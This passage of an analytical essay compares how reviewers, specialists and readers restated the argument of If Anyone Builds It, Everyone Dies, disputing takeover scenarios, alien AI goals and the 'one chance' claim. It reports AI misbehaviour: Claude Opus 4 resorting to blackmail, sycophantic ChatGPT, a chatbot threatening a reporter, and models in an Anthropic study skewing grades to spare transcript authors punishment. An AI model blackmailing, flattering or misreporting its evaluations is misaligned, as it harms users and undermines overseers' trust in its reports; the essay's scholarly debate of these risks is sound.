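| Publishers Weekly | Mixed | "If" kept, current methods left out | Lack of concern for people kept, training left out | Kept | Kept |
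| Kirkus Reviews | Favourable | Blurred: people must contain the systems | Kept | Softened: humanity "may not survive" | Kept, then blurred by talk of control |
| Reason | Hostile | Changed: superintelligence is inevitable | Kept | Kept, rounded up to certainty | Widened to all AI research |
| Marcus | Mixed | Changed: superintelligence is inevitable | Changed: machines seek to eliminate people | Rounded up to certainty | Kept in a few words |

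Some of the book's endorsers softened its argument in the same way as Kirkus. In MIRI's launch announcement, Emma Sky of Yale says that slightly misaligned systems "could spell the end of human civilization", and Bengio praises a scenario of how AI's risks "could drastically transform the world". Endorsers have to choose words they can defend as their own, so these quotes may show what Sky and Bengio believed rather than how they read the book. The journalist Matthew Yglesias distinguished his own view from the book's. He doubted that superintelligence was imminent, endorsed the conditional claim that building it with current understanding would be profoundly dangerous, and said he didn't find zero odds of survival credible.

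Headlines left out the book's condition that someone must first build superintelligence, whether or not the reviewer admired the book. The Times headed Tom Whipple's admiring review "AI — it's going to kill us all", and New Scientist headed Jacob Aron's hostile one "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". Wired's article was called "The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All". The headlines also use the word "AI", though the book is about superintelligence, so readers could think they refer to the chatbots already in use.

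The San Francisco Chronicle's headline quoted the second half of the thesis, "Everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", but left out the condition "if anyone builds it", so a reader who saw only the headline would misunderstand the claim. Even so, MIRI's launch announcement listed the Chronicle's and the Times's pieces as two of its writer's favourites from the early coverage. The Guardian's headline kept the condition by using the book's full title, but added "how AI could kill us all", which is weaker than the book's claim that everyone would die.

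### Killing on purpose

In Marcus's restatement, the book's second premise was that any AI smarter than any human "will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans". This mistakes a side effect for an aim, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine to treat people roughly as road-builders treat whatever lives on the route. Zvi reports that Marcus argued against the premise by pointing out that existing systems have shown no malice, but the book's argument doesn't depend on malice. Kindly behaviour in today's systems would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares only if it showed that the systems care about people and will go on caring.

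Other reviewers used words that suggest the same mistake. Steven Levy, in Wired, referred to "the idea that software will murder us all", and murder requires intent. In a passage reprinted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), Grace Byron of the Washington Post wrote that the book spends chapter after chapter showing why its authors think AI is "so dangerously unpredictable and violent". "Unpredictable" is accurate, but "violent" is misleading for a machine that would use people's atoms without having any feelings about the people, even though the result would be violent. Both are loose phrases in longer articles, and they mislead readers less than the same mistake in a numbered premise.

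A commenter under Zvi's post raised an objection that does address the book's mechanism. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would run on chips that wear out, and that replacing them takes mines, factories, power stations and the knowledge of tens of millions of workers, so even a machine with no feelings about people would have a reason to keep them alive. The dispute is then about whether robots could ever run the whole supply chain, and what would happen to people if they did. The commenter still thought superintelligence hugely risky and rejected only the certainty of extinction.

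Marcus's other complaint was about the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI takes over the world. He said that the authors strung together many unlikely events, and that a long enough string is very unlikely to happen. The arithmetic is correct for a single plan. A plan with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works about 3% of the time. But the authors present the story as one possible route, and Zvi answers that the AI in it keeps trying different approaches and has others in reserve. With ten such independent plans, at least one would work about 27% of the time.

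Marcus has a better case when he argues that the plans' chances of success are not independent. He thought that people would fight back after a failed attack, making later plans less likely to succeed than the first. Zvi doubted that anyone would shut down the world's data centres at the first sign of trouble. Readers can take either side, but the thesis doesn't depend on one particular chain of events, and Publishers Weekly's reviewer had reported that the authors say they can't predict the path.

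### What the authors want banned

The book's proposed remedy angered reviewers most, and two of them overstated its scope. Reason's reviewer wrote that "all AI research must stop immediately" and that the authors want governments to make AI research a crime. Publishers Weekly's reviewer more accurately described a ban on research that could result in superintelligence. Details in Reason's own review support this narrower version. The reviewer reports that nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight, a limit that would be unnecessary if all AI research were illegal.

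The plan for enforcing the ban is drastic even when reported accurately. According to Reason, an international coalition would destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. The reviewer called this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and thought it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. The objection is that enforcement would be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent, and people who accept the authors' 98% figure will weigh that very differently from people who don't.

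In The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, the reviewer wrote that the authors want nuclear powers to track all AI research and to "strike militarily any country engaging in such practices". This widens the ban to all research and makes countries the target, whereas the authors would attack data centres. Under the reviewer's version, a country could be bombed because a university laboratory used AI to study medical images. This is a serious distortion of the proposed remedy. However, an airstrike on another country's data centre is still an attack on that country, and the reviewer's fear that it could start a nuclear war doesn't depend on the exaggeration. The Spectator also published an admiring article by Paul Wood, who kept the hopeful part of the argument and wrote that "our fate is still in our own hands".

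Byron complained instead that the book's instructions are vague. This is odd given the eight-chip limit that Reason cited and MIRI's draft treaty, unless she meant instructions for ordinary people. One sympathetic reader whom Zvi quotes also wanted a simpler way for a regular person to help. Byron also said that AI is here and "there's no undoing that". This doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to prevent a machine that doesn't exist yet and would allow at least some of the AI that does. Her criticism was stronger when she said she would have preferred a book about more than extinction, and listed other reasons to oppose AI that this one passes over, such as job losses, racism and damage to the environment.

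### Did the New York Times say the book had no definitions?

Stephen Marche covered three books on AI for the New York Times and disliked this one most, comparing it to a Scientology manual. In the sentence that caused a dispute, he wrote that "Critics of A.I. doomerism" find several flaws in that way of thinking, including that it "fails to define the terms of its discussion", and he gave intelligence, superintelligence and will as examples of undefined terms. *A.I. Primers* (Simanaitis, 2025), a retired writer's blog post, quotes Marche at length, including this sentence.

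Adler protested in a post, reproduced in the LessWrong roundup, that the New York Times had made false claims about the book. He said the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20, and that anyone was free to dispute the definitions. He was right about the book's contents. The best evidence is that Reason's hostile reviewer quoted the definition of intelligence in order to attack it.

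Adler was less exact about the review. He wrote that the newspaper said the *book* doesn't define its terms, whereas Marche attributed the complaint to unnamed critics and aimed it at a way of thinking. But Marche put the complaint right after a remark about the book's blunt title and didn't tell readers that the book defines two of the three words, so most people would assume he meant the book. Adler misreported what Marche wrote but described fairly well what readers would take from it. Whoever is responsible, the error concerns how carefully the authors argue and doesn't affect the five parts of their claim.

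Adler gave no page for the third word, which is the interesting one. Elsewhere in the same article, Marche wrote that Richard Susskind, the author of *How to Think About AI*, was "absolutely correct" that people lack the vocabulary to describe these systems and fall back on language about humans. Marche said he had waited years for somebody to put this in a book. His main worry was probably that a machine can't have a will in the ordinary sense, and defining the other two words wouldn't settle that.

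Simanaitis copied Marche's attribution to the critics unchanged. He decided not to read the book because he admired Marche's writing so much.

### Hostile reviewers who got it right

Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic was about as harsh as Marche's. He called the book rambling, condescending and shallow, and said that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence. He granted that they were earnest and "not grifters", but said they were "just wrong". Becker disputed the evidence without changing the book's claim. His readers could also compare his account with a long extract from the second chapter, which The Atlantic had recently printed.

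Ian Leslie, reviewing the book in The Observer, enjoyed it but wasn't convinced that superintelligence was imminent or that, if it did emerge, it would probably destroy humanity. He treated these as separate questions, whereas Reason's reviewer conflated them. Only the second doubt contradicts the book's thesis, and the first bears mainly on how urgent a treaty is.

Aron, in New Scientist, called the argument readable and compelling but "fatally flawed", and thought people should spend their effort on real problems such as climate change. The LessWrong roundup criticizes him for explaining the flaw only by disputing what it means for a machine to want something, and says the book answers that point in detail. Even if it does, a reviewer can find the answer unconvincing without misreporting the book. The headline on his review, however, was misleading.

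Levy came closest to changing his mind in public. He instinctively felt that the book's scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", but he couldn't be sure they were wrong, and he thought its plan for preventing disaster was even less likely than the disaster. Whipple, the Times reviewer, found the argument credible but hoped it was mistaken, because he could see no way to avoid the outcome. He was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book because they think people can still avoid it. Whipple presented this pessimism as his own view, though a reader who attributed it to them would wrongly conclude that they see no remedy.

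Later evidence can strengthen or weaken the book's thesis, but it doesn't change how accurately these restatements represent it. A reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes had argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When he republished the review, he added a note about a new report from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would.

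The reviewer thought this might be a sign that models were beginning to want things. The result is at least some evidence against the view that models only carry out the task they are given, although a model could have picked up a reluctance to punish from the human writing it learned from. Wanting to spare somebody a punishment is also much more humane than the wants Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If the finding holds up, the reviewer's objection to the book is weaker, but his account of its argument was already accurate. Reason's account would still need correcting even if a company announced a superintelligence tomorrow, because Yudkowsky and Soares never said that superintelligence was inevitable.

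## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: how specialists restated and disputed the argument

Reviewers who already knew the subject restated *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* better than the press did in two respects. Nearly all understood that Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect, and most presented the prediction as conditional on someone building superintelligence. They were no better at mentioning that the thesis covers only superintelligence built with something like present methods. Several also made an error of their own, reporting that Yudkowsky and Soares think people can predict or learn nothing, when the book says they can predict or learn too little.

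### Six summaries of the argument

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, and Shakeel Hashim reviewed it for Transformer, a publication about AI. Kelsey Piper, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, wrote *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* for The Argument. Hanson read the book on publication day and then posted *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* The most hostile account is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They wrote it for the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and began by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Peter Wildeford wrote the fullest summary, which Max Harms reproduces in *Contra Collier on IABIED*.

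| Summary | Present methods | Why its goals go wrong | Why people die | Only one chance | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildeford | Kept, with "foreseeable" methods added | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Barnett and colleagues | Kept | Kept | Kept, later blurred with malice | Kept | Left out |
| Piper | Left out of her premises | Kept | Kept | Replaced by a case against waiting | Kept |
| Hashim | Implied | Kept | Softened: it "could end badly" | Reduced to a possible lack of warning | Kept |
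| Collier | Left out | Kept, with runaway self-improvement added | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Hanson | Left out | Kept, later exaggerated | Kept | Kept | Left out |

The core paragraph of Hashim's review is much milder than the book. He wrote that an AI's goals would be likely to conflict with ours and that this could end badly, which could also describe outcomes far less severe than extinction. Elsewhere in the review, he quoted the authors' view that superhuman AI "would kill us all," so his readers could correct the impression. Another admiring reviewer presented the basic case as a "maybe," writing that people displaced chimpanzees and perhaps AI will displace people. Collier remarked that Scott Alexander and Zvi both recommended the book, though they were much less certain than its authors. Reviewers who think the risk is lower than a book claims may soften its argument without noticing.

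Piper handled the "if" in the title best. She thought the leading laboratories would probably fall far short of general superintelligence, but explained that one can expect this and still agree that everyone dies if anyone builds it. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was less careful and, according to Zvi, complained that the book presents doom as a foregone conclusion.

Wildeford's summary begins with the claim that superintelligence "will happen eventually". This has some basis, because Yudkowsky and Soares write on page 5 that people will "predictably" develop it at some point. That line also partly excuses Reason's reviewer and Marcus for using the word "inevitably", though the prediction assumes that nobody intervenes.

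Harms, who defends the book, changed its condition in another way. He wrote that the "it" in the title is "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world". This makes the title close to a truism, since a machine that can take over and has the wrong goals is dangerous almost by definition. The controversial part of the thesis is that any superintelligence built with present methods would have the wrong goals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft, explained "it" more accurately as "sufficiently powerful AI", though he too didn't mention that the thesis is about AI built with present methods.

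### Hanson's paraphrase

Hanson restated the core argument that nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful, because knowing how a mind was trained "tells you little" about what it will want in other circumstances. According to this argument, most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. He added that joyful or valuable states of mind are rare and so unlikely to result from any particular training process.

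Hanson thought this argument proved too much, because it would apply to any descendants who change, including human ones. If future people divide into a small group, "us", and a much larger and more powerful group, "them", and both change in ways nobody can foresee, the same reasoning implies that "they" will kill "us". Few people accept that conclusion about their great-grandchildren, so Hanson suspected the reasoning. He listed three claims a reader could doubt: that joy is very rare, that training lets one predict "nothing at all", and that people can influence an AI only early on.

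Zvi Mowshowitz answered all three doubts in the LessWrong roundup *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*. He replied to the doubt about predicting nothing with "This claim was not made", and said that Hanson's version was much stronger than the actual claim.

The passages that Hanson himself copied from the book support Zvi on the wording. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there will be a "simple, predictable relationship" between what companies train for and what they get, which doesn't rule out a complicated one. They also write that the link is "possibly not predictable in principle", and they would have had no reason to include "possibly" if they thought prediction hopeless. In the online supplement, they say current AIs steer in directions that "only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Since companies train these systems to be helpful, Yudkowsky and Soares can evidently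 infer something about the result from the training.

Hanson had changed his accurate "little" to an inaccurate "nothing" within a few paragraphs, though his objection hardly needs the stronger word. A commenter made a point similar to Zvi's, that the authors deny only that people can predict the details. Hanson answered that this would not be enough for their argument, because developers who could predict the broad features of an AI's values could build AIs whose broad features they liked. The authors do rule that out, calling a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however anyone trained it. Hanson's exaggeration is therefore a minor distortion.

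Zvi made a comparable slip when correcting him. He introduced Hanson's summary as a quotation from the book and printed it under the book's initials, although Hanson had labelled it "my paraphrase". Anyone who relied on the roundup would think Yudkowsky and Soares had written "they will kill us. QED."

Hanson's more important omission was the condition about methods. A sentence he quoted covers only artificial intelligences "created by any method remotely resembling the current methods", but his summary has no such limit. The limit helps explain why the authors might fear AI more than their own descendants, who start with human minds and are raised by people who care about them. Current methods start with a network of numbers that nobody can interpret.

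Someone Hanson addressed as an author of the book replied under his post, using an engine to make much the same distinction. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but that doesn't mean every change to an engine's design will break it. A competent engineer's changes may be fine, but random changes to the blueprint won't be. Hanson responded that the book doesn't discuss such knowledgeable changes, and asked why people should find them easier to make in their descendants than in AIs. By then, each side had stated the other's position well enough to disagree about it.

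Zvi thought the doubt about joy was reasonable but said the authors had deliberately not answered readers who would accept human extinction. This understates what is in the book. Hanson quotes a passage in which the authors imagine an AI living happily after people are gone and say they don't expect it, and Piper reports that they spend some time rebutting the idea that superior AIs ought to replace people. Nobody disputed what the authors claim about early influence, but Zvi thought they had argued for it at length.

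### Zero odds, or 2 per cent

The authors put the odds of survival at 0.5% to 2%, according to Zvi's roundup, so Yglesias misstated their view when he rejected "the 0% odds of survival". The mistake is easy to make because "everyone dies" in the title allows no exceptions.

The correction makes little practical difference, since a reader who finds 0% implausible is unlikely to accept 2%. Yglesias also had not used the 0% figure to dismiss the book.

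The replacement figure isn't very secure either, since Zvi credited it to commenters, not to a page of the book. Another reviewer, who had asked the authors' institute why he should fund it, found it "cagey" about its probabilities and guessed 95% to 99% for AI wiping out humanity. That probability is slightly different because it also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence. For example, if there were a 95% chance of somebody building it and a 98% chance of everyone then dying, the chance of extinction would be about 93%.

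Zvi was less sure than the authors and added "[Probably]" to his title. He called 98% confidence in extinction extreme, but "a lot less absurd" than 2%. In the exchange he reprints, Jeffrey Ladish argued that people this confident would be doing the world a disservice if they hid it, and hoped that critics would be as hard on anyone who confidently predicts survival. Joscha Bach asked whether any view could be more extreme than "if anyone builds AI everyone dies". He left out "super", which makes the claim false, since people have already built AI. Oliver Habryka answered that many people are more extreme, since they want to ban image generators today. Bach was talking about how certain the authors are and Habryka about how much people want to ban, so they could both be right.

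### What Collier thought the authors had left out

Collier is a self-described rationalist who worries about superintelligence and had read the authors' earlier work. She found the book more accessible than that work but "significantly less coherent", full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. If she is right, some of the argument was already missing from the book before reviewers restated it.

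Collier's main example is speed. In her account of the institute's older view, an AI that is better than people at AI research will set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself, with each version better at this than the last, until a single system exceeds all of humanity. Fast takeoff is the broader idea that AI will pass quickly from below human ability to above it on most intellectual tasks, whatever the cause. Collier considered fast takeoff essential to the authors' near-certainty and to their claim that humanity gets only one attempt, but they gave it two sentences in the introduction.

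Collier also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had kept an old conclusion after changing the reasons for it. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand, and he argued that its values would shift drastically as it improved itself. In the book, he and Soares argue that AIs will have alien values because developers grow them instead of crafting them. If superintelligence would warp any values, Collier reasoned, it shouldn't matter how developers made the earlier, weaker systems. She added that if current systems are evidence, the book should mention that current techniques have largely fixed the problems it cites. One of its examples is the chatbot that threatened a New York Times reporter, but such hostility had become very rare for ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

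Harms replied that the book's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In the story midway through the book, the AI can't improve itself much until after people have lost control, and he says the authors wrote it that way on purpose. He went through Wildeford's points and concluded that AI could have alien goals, and a reason to seek power, whether progress was fast or slow. The authors also don't insist on a single AI. They write that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman machines waiting for the right day.

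Harms has the stronger case on this point, and Collier partly agreed. In an earlier version of her review, which Harms quotes, she called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". In the current version, that phrase is gone and she asks instead why the authors expect a fast takeoff. In a comment on Harms's post, Collier said she had chosen the most extreme formulation, "which I now agree is not accurate". But she maintained that the authors' scenario needs a radical discontinuity, a large jump in ability between the first dangerous system and the ones before it.

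Other well-informed readers also thought the case depended on a sudden jump in capability. Zvi reports that MacAskill thought so, and disagrees with him. The reviewer who had dealt with the institute liked the book, but complained that its story relies on an invented technique that suddenly makes one AI much more capable. He thought that if the authors considered such a technique likely, they should have argued for it at length. Harms is right that this is not an explosion of self-improvement. But several friendly or expert readers thought the argument rests on a premise its authors reject, so the authors probably did not explain well enough what it does rest on.

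Ladish told Collier that she had not passed the authors' "ITT", or ideological Turing test, which a person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent's allies would accept it as their own. Her summary of the book does badly by that standard, though her summary of the old writings might do well. In effect, she had checked the book against the blog posts and treated every difference as a loss. Harms thought the book was better for leaving out the intelligence explosion. He said that one of the most useful things he had learned from the book was how little the argument needed it.

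Piper shared Collier's complaint about missing premises. She listed three premises that the authors argue for: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. She said they also rely on two more that they "barely" argue for. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that merely answers questions well and has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. She found it exasperating to "reconstruct half its argument".

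Piper's criticism of the book over the question-answering machine is a little harsh, because the book's argument that training favours goal-seeking systems is relevant. But that argument shows only that developers are likely to produce goal-seeking systems, not that they couldn't build a brilliant question-answering machine if they tried. A reader could accept every stated premise and still think that building one was a way to avoid catastrophe, so the gap matters to the conclusion.

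Hashim's example is weaker. He wrote that the authors don't satisfactorily explain why an AI with different goals would exterminate people, when people keep monkeys around. According to Collier, the authors spend a whole chapter on this question and answer five objections, including that people might make good pets and that the AI might not care enough to kill anybody. Hashim may well have found the answers unconvincing, but the authors did address the question.

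### The website behind the book

Every chapter ends with a code that readers can scan for further arguments online. One of Hashim's readers defended the authors by pointing to one of these pages, on why AIs wouldn't keep people around as people have kept horses. The same reader added that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, so the monkeys are a poor reason for optimism.

The book's online supplement fills in some of what the book leaves out. Piper looked there for missing steps and usually found them, but noted that even fewer people will check the website than finish the book. The supplement also has gaps. In the *Resources for Chapter 4*, the authors list questions they skip because the chapter covers them "implicitly", including how gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts an AI's numbers during training, differs from natural selection. Whether their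 analogy with evolution works depends largely on that difference, and a reader who missed an implicit answer in the book won't find an explicit one on that page. The *Resources for Chapter 2* likewise don't cover how developers grow an AI, leaving that to the book. One LessWrong contributor argued that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection, since trainers choose the traits they want, and a commenter could not find a reply to this in the Chapter 4 resources.

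The supplement makes a large difference to how readers understand the remedy, because someone who knew only the limit of eight advanced chips could easily imagine inspectors seizing home computers. Collier reported that mainstream safety organisations think the limit would "tank the global economy". Harms treated this as her own opinion and answered it from the website. The authors explain there that one common chip costs around $30,000 and needs a data centre's power and cooling, so eight cost over $200,000 and few private owners would notice the rule. They would also let people keep using ChatGPT and would make exceptions for supervised medical AI.

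It would be unfair to accuse reviewers of distorting the book because they missed something that is only on the website, but they should check there before claiming that the authors have no answer at all.

### Prose as a defence against misreading

Hashim's larger complaint was about style. He agreed with the message but found the book painful to read. One of his examples was a parable that begins by assuring readers that nothing like it ever happened, "it being just a parable".

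In Zvi's roundup, commentator Arthur B suggested that Yudkowsky picked up such habits after years of seemingly wilful misunderstanding. He gave the example of having to explain that a thought experiment can be informative without being realistic, which is what Hashim's example does. Zvi agreed that much of what looks like bad writing is "necessary shadowboxing" against misreadings. Collier used the same word as a criticism, because she thought Yudkowsky and Soares spent so long shadowboxing against old opponents that they failed to make their own case.

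The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the exchange supported it with more than an impression. If it is right, earlier misreadings affected the book itself, since each paragraph that heads off an old misunderstanding takes space from something a newcomer needs. Hashim noticed that the book mentions chains of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers) without adequately explaining the term.

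### Does the Mechanize essay describe the argument it rejects?

Barnett and colleagues at first describe the book's argument very well. They limit it to AI built with present methods and include its claim that people would die as a side effect, which makes their account closer to the original than most of the friendly summaries. They also quote the book and its supplement at length, so readers can check much of what they say next.

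Their main charge is that the case is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the thesis would be false if a company built a superintelligence with present methods and people survived. But nobody would choose to run that experiment, and Barnett and colleagues make the more careful charge that the case is "functionally unfalsifiable", their term for a theory that predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do and nothing testable about earlier ones.

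Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from existing systems. In the supplement they list six kinds of case, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. They say these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognisably human, since Hitler, for example, was a real person. This is a good objection, and Collier made a similar one about the jealous chatbot. But it depends on the theory having testable consequences, since otherwise the evidence couldn't count against it.

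The underlying objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat good and bad AI behaviour differently as evidence. They count blackmail as evidence of alien drives, but write in the supplement that an AI's friendliness is "just not very much evidence", because trainers rewarded it for sounding friendly. Collier called the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", which describes the problem better than "unfalsifiable" does. Some of this difference is reasonable, because it is more informative when a system blackmails people despite being trained not to than when it says the polite things it was trained to say. But Yudkowsky and Soares would be more persuasive if they named some behaviour in current systems that would make them less worried.

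The essay restates the argument less accurately as it goes on. Barnett and colleagues write that users rarely if ever catch AIs "plotting to kill everyone", as the theory "would most naturally predict". But the theory doesn't predict this of weak systems, because a system with strange goals has little reason to plot when it can't win. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a period in which an AI is not yet powerful enough to kill everybody, in a passage the essay quotes later. Barnett and colleagues then compare them to somebody who suspects a colleague's home-made cookies of being poisoned, and write of AIs "secretly harboring malicious motives". This replaces indifference with malice and contradicts the accurate summary near the top of the essay. A reader who remembered only the cookies would be seriously wrong about the mechanism.

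Their objection to the analogy with evolution is stronger. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain little information compared with its brain and nothing that it learned during its life, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter in the network. They therefore think that training resembles a child's upbringing more than the evolution of a species. Children raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. If the comparison holds, developers can expect to get roughly what they train for. This disagreement is about how AI works and doesn't depend on misreporting the book.

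### One chance or many

Collier rejects the claim that humanity gets only one attempt, as do Barnett and colleagues. Barnett and colleagues say that OpenAI made its models more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5 the way companies made cars and planes safe, by building them, watching them fail and fixing the faults. They see no sharp line between a powerless machine and an all-powerful one. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. If AIs spend a long time at an intermediate level of power like that, people can learn from their misbehaviour.

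Collier wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares believe studying current systems can't teach us "anything at all". Like Hanson, Collier overstated the claim by changing little to nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers can test ideas only before an AI becomes powerful enough to win, which assumes that testing can teach them something. Zvi states their view more accurately, saying that people will learn a lot from present systems but not nearly enough.

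Harms compared the situation to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, because a failure would kill everybody. What they already know about spacecraft is useful, but it doesn't give them a second try. Slow progress doesn't remove this problem, since there will still be a first AI that could defeat humanity. In the supplement, the authors compare AIs to dragons that will roast their captors once they are grown, whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

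Harms also granted that a long period with weaker systems would be valuable practice. He and the critics disagree about whether work that aligns an AI will still be relevant once the AI is a little stronger. Collier's best evidence is that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. Ladish thought Collier had misdescribed the book, but agreed that this prediction had turned out "quite wrong" and that AIs in that range might help researchers solve the problem before stronger ones arrive.

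## What ordinary readers and audiences took away

Specialists such as Collier and Harms publicly corrected one another's summaries, but most readers have nobody to check theirs. Some readers post their accounts on personal sites or on the book-review sites Goodreads and StoryGraph. The examples below come mainly from people who are neither professional reviewers nor AI specialists, and who wrote enough about a book's argument for their account to be compared with it.

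Several of the reader examples for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* come from the 30 reviews, out of 938, that Goodreads displayed first in March 2026. Most of the examples for *The Precipice* come from the top of a list of 636 reviews on the Goodreads page for the Czech edition, *Nad propastí. Existenční riziko a budoucnost lidstva*, where the leading reviews are in English. The few examples for *Human Compatible* were posted on separate sites. None of the examples concerns *The Alignment Problem*, so they can't show how well ordinary readers understood Christian.

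People who post reviews online aren't typical readers, since most readers never post anything, and a few of these reviewers hadn't read the whole book. One Goodreads member began a long attack on Yudkowsky and Soares with "Will not read", and another stopped after the story of the AI takeover and flipped through the rest. At least one reviewer, the StoryGraph member schumachr, read *The Precipice* for a required ethics class.

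Star ratings are weak evidence of whether readers understood a book's argument, because a reader can give five stars to a book they have misunderstood. On Goodreads, four- and five-star ratings make up 76% of the total for *Human Compatible*, 73% for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and 70% for *The Precipice*. These proportions are close even though the books make very different claims.

### Russell's principles and Ord's odds

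Lovelace (2021), a professor of transport data science who had never read a book on AI before, restated Russell's remedy accurately. His *Human compatible book review* set out all three principles and explained that they could lead to machines that regularly check whether what they think people want is what people actually want. He explained the danger less clearly. He reported that superintelligent AI leads to humanity's demise in several of the book's scenarios, but never quite gave Russell's reason, which is that the AI's objective is badly specified. His readers have to infer this from his advice not to tell machines to "do this at any expense".

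Shorter summaries of the same remedy were less precise. According to a one-line summary on another book site, Hardcover, on its page for *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, people can prevent catastrophe by following three basic principles. That makes the remedy sound more settled than Russell did, since he admitted that he had no working example, though he also wrote that his approach should eventually lead to machines that pose no threat. An advance reader on NetGalley described the aim as making sure that AI "follows the right objectives". A reader new to the subject could mistake this for the approach Russell rejects, in which engineers try to give a machine the right objective at the start.

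Two readers of *The Precipice*, Ryan Boissonneault on Goodreads and huddycleve on StoryGraph, applied Ord's one-in-six estimate to AI alone. That estimate covers all the risks combined, and Ord's figure for AI is one in ten. Both readers thought one in six was absurdly high, though they might well have rejected one in ten too.

Boissonneault also objected that AI systems are no more likely to be malicious than benevolent, because computer code has no consciousness or evil motives, but Ord's argument doesn't depend on AI having either. huddycleve fairly paraphrased Ord's scenario as a small group of intelligences that makes decisions without regard for human wellbeing and persuades people to carry them out. huddycleve then said that Ord had "just restated the problem of neoliberal, late stage capitalism". The comparison is huddycleve's own opinion, but it leaves out that people could never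 reverse the scenario, which is why Ord considers it existential.

Other Goodreads readers got the numbers right, including one who pasted in Ord's whole table. Another, who disliked the book, described its subject as nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, "with some pandemic stuff", although Ord rates engineered pandemics as more than 30 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as either nuclear war or climate change. A BookWyrm reader of *The Precipice* correctly reported that Ord ranks AI above every other risk, but disagreed with the ranking and couldn't "get on board with" it.

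### What happened to the "if" on Goodreads

Some ordinary readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* kept a condition that newspaper reviewers had dropped, which limits the thesis to AI built with current techniques and present understanding. A Goodreads member called Cav quoted the thesis in full. Tanja Berg instead wrote that within a few years one of the billionaires racing to build AI would create a superintelligence that destroys us, the earth and the universe. Berg added that the book claims to offer some hope, "but I honestly couldn't find it". That hope rests on the "if" in the title, because the authors think people can still decide not to build superintelligence.

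Morgan Blackledge's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the title but drops its condition when describing Yudkowsky's view. It says he all but guarantees that superintelligence "will inevitably exterminate humanity at some point". Blackledge later considers how many greedy or power-hungry people might build a superintelligence and decides that the matter is "a done deal". That forecast is defensible, but it is Blackledge's own. The review also gives Yudkowsky's probability of doom as 99.999%, which makes survival at least 500 times less likely than the authors reportedly think, though Blackledge was clearly not aiming for precision.

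Several of these readers misstated the book's remedy. Faith wrote that it proposes international cooperation "to control superintelligence", when it wants governments to cooperate so that nobody builds one. This is a serious distortion, because the book argues that nobody knows how to control such a machine. Brad Lyerla correctly described the mechanism as a competition for resources between machines and people, but came away thinking that humanity was in a race to solve alignment first. A one-star reviewer wrote that the book asks policymakers to bomb AI labs, when it would allow strikes on data centres that break an international ban.

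Another member, Andre, added the condition that the machine must become self-aware and start to improve itself for the bad outcome to follow. A reader who believed this would think a machine without self-awareness was safe. But the book sets aside whether machines are conscious and defines wanting by outward behaviour, as another hostile reviewer on the same page noticed.

A posted review can also leave out something its writer later understands, and most people don't reread a book to check their review. Manny, who has more than 16,000 followers on the site, came to think that a superintelligence might settle elsewhere in the Solar System and leave the Earth alone. Manny then reread the first part of the book and found a paragraph, forgotten or never properly noticed, in which the authors ask why such a machine would bother to spare the Earth. Manny added it to the review a couple of weeks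 after posting.

### A semi-outsider on LessWrong

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* contains a better summary than most of the newspapers managed. Its writer has a background in academic social science and national security, had not thought much about AI risk, and picked up the book because of Scott Alexander's review. The summary has five steps:

1. Training gives systems like today's language models strange wants that nobody can predict.
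2. These wants will probably have nothing to do with human welfare, for or against.
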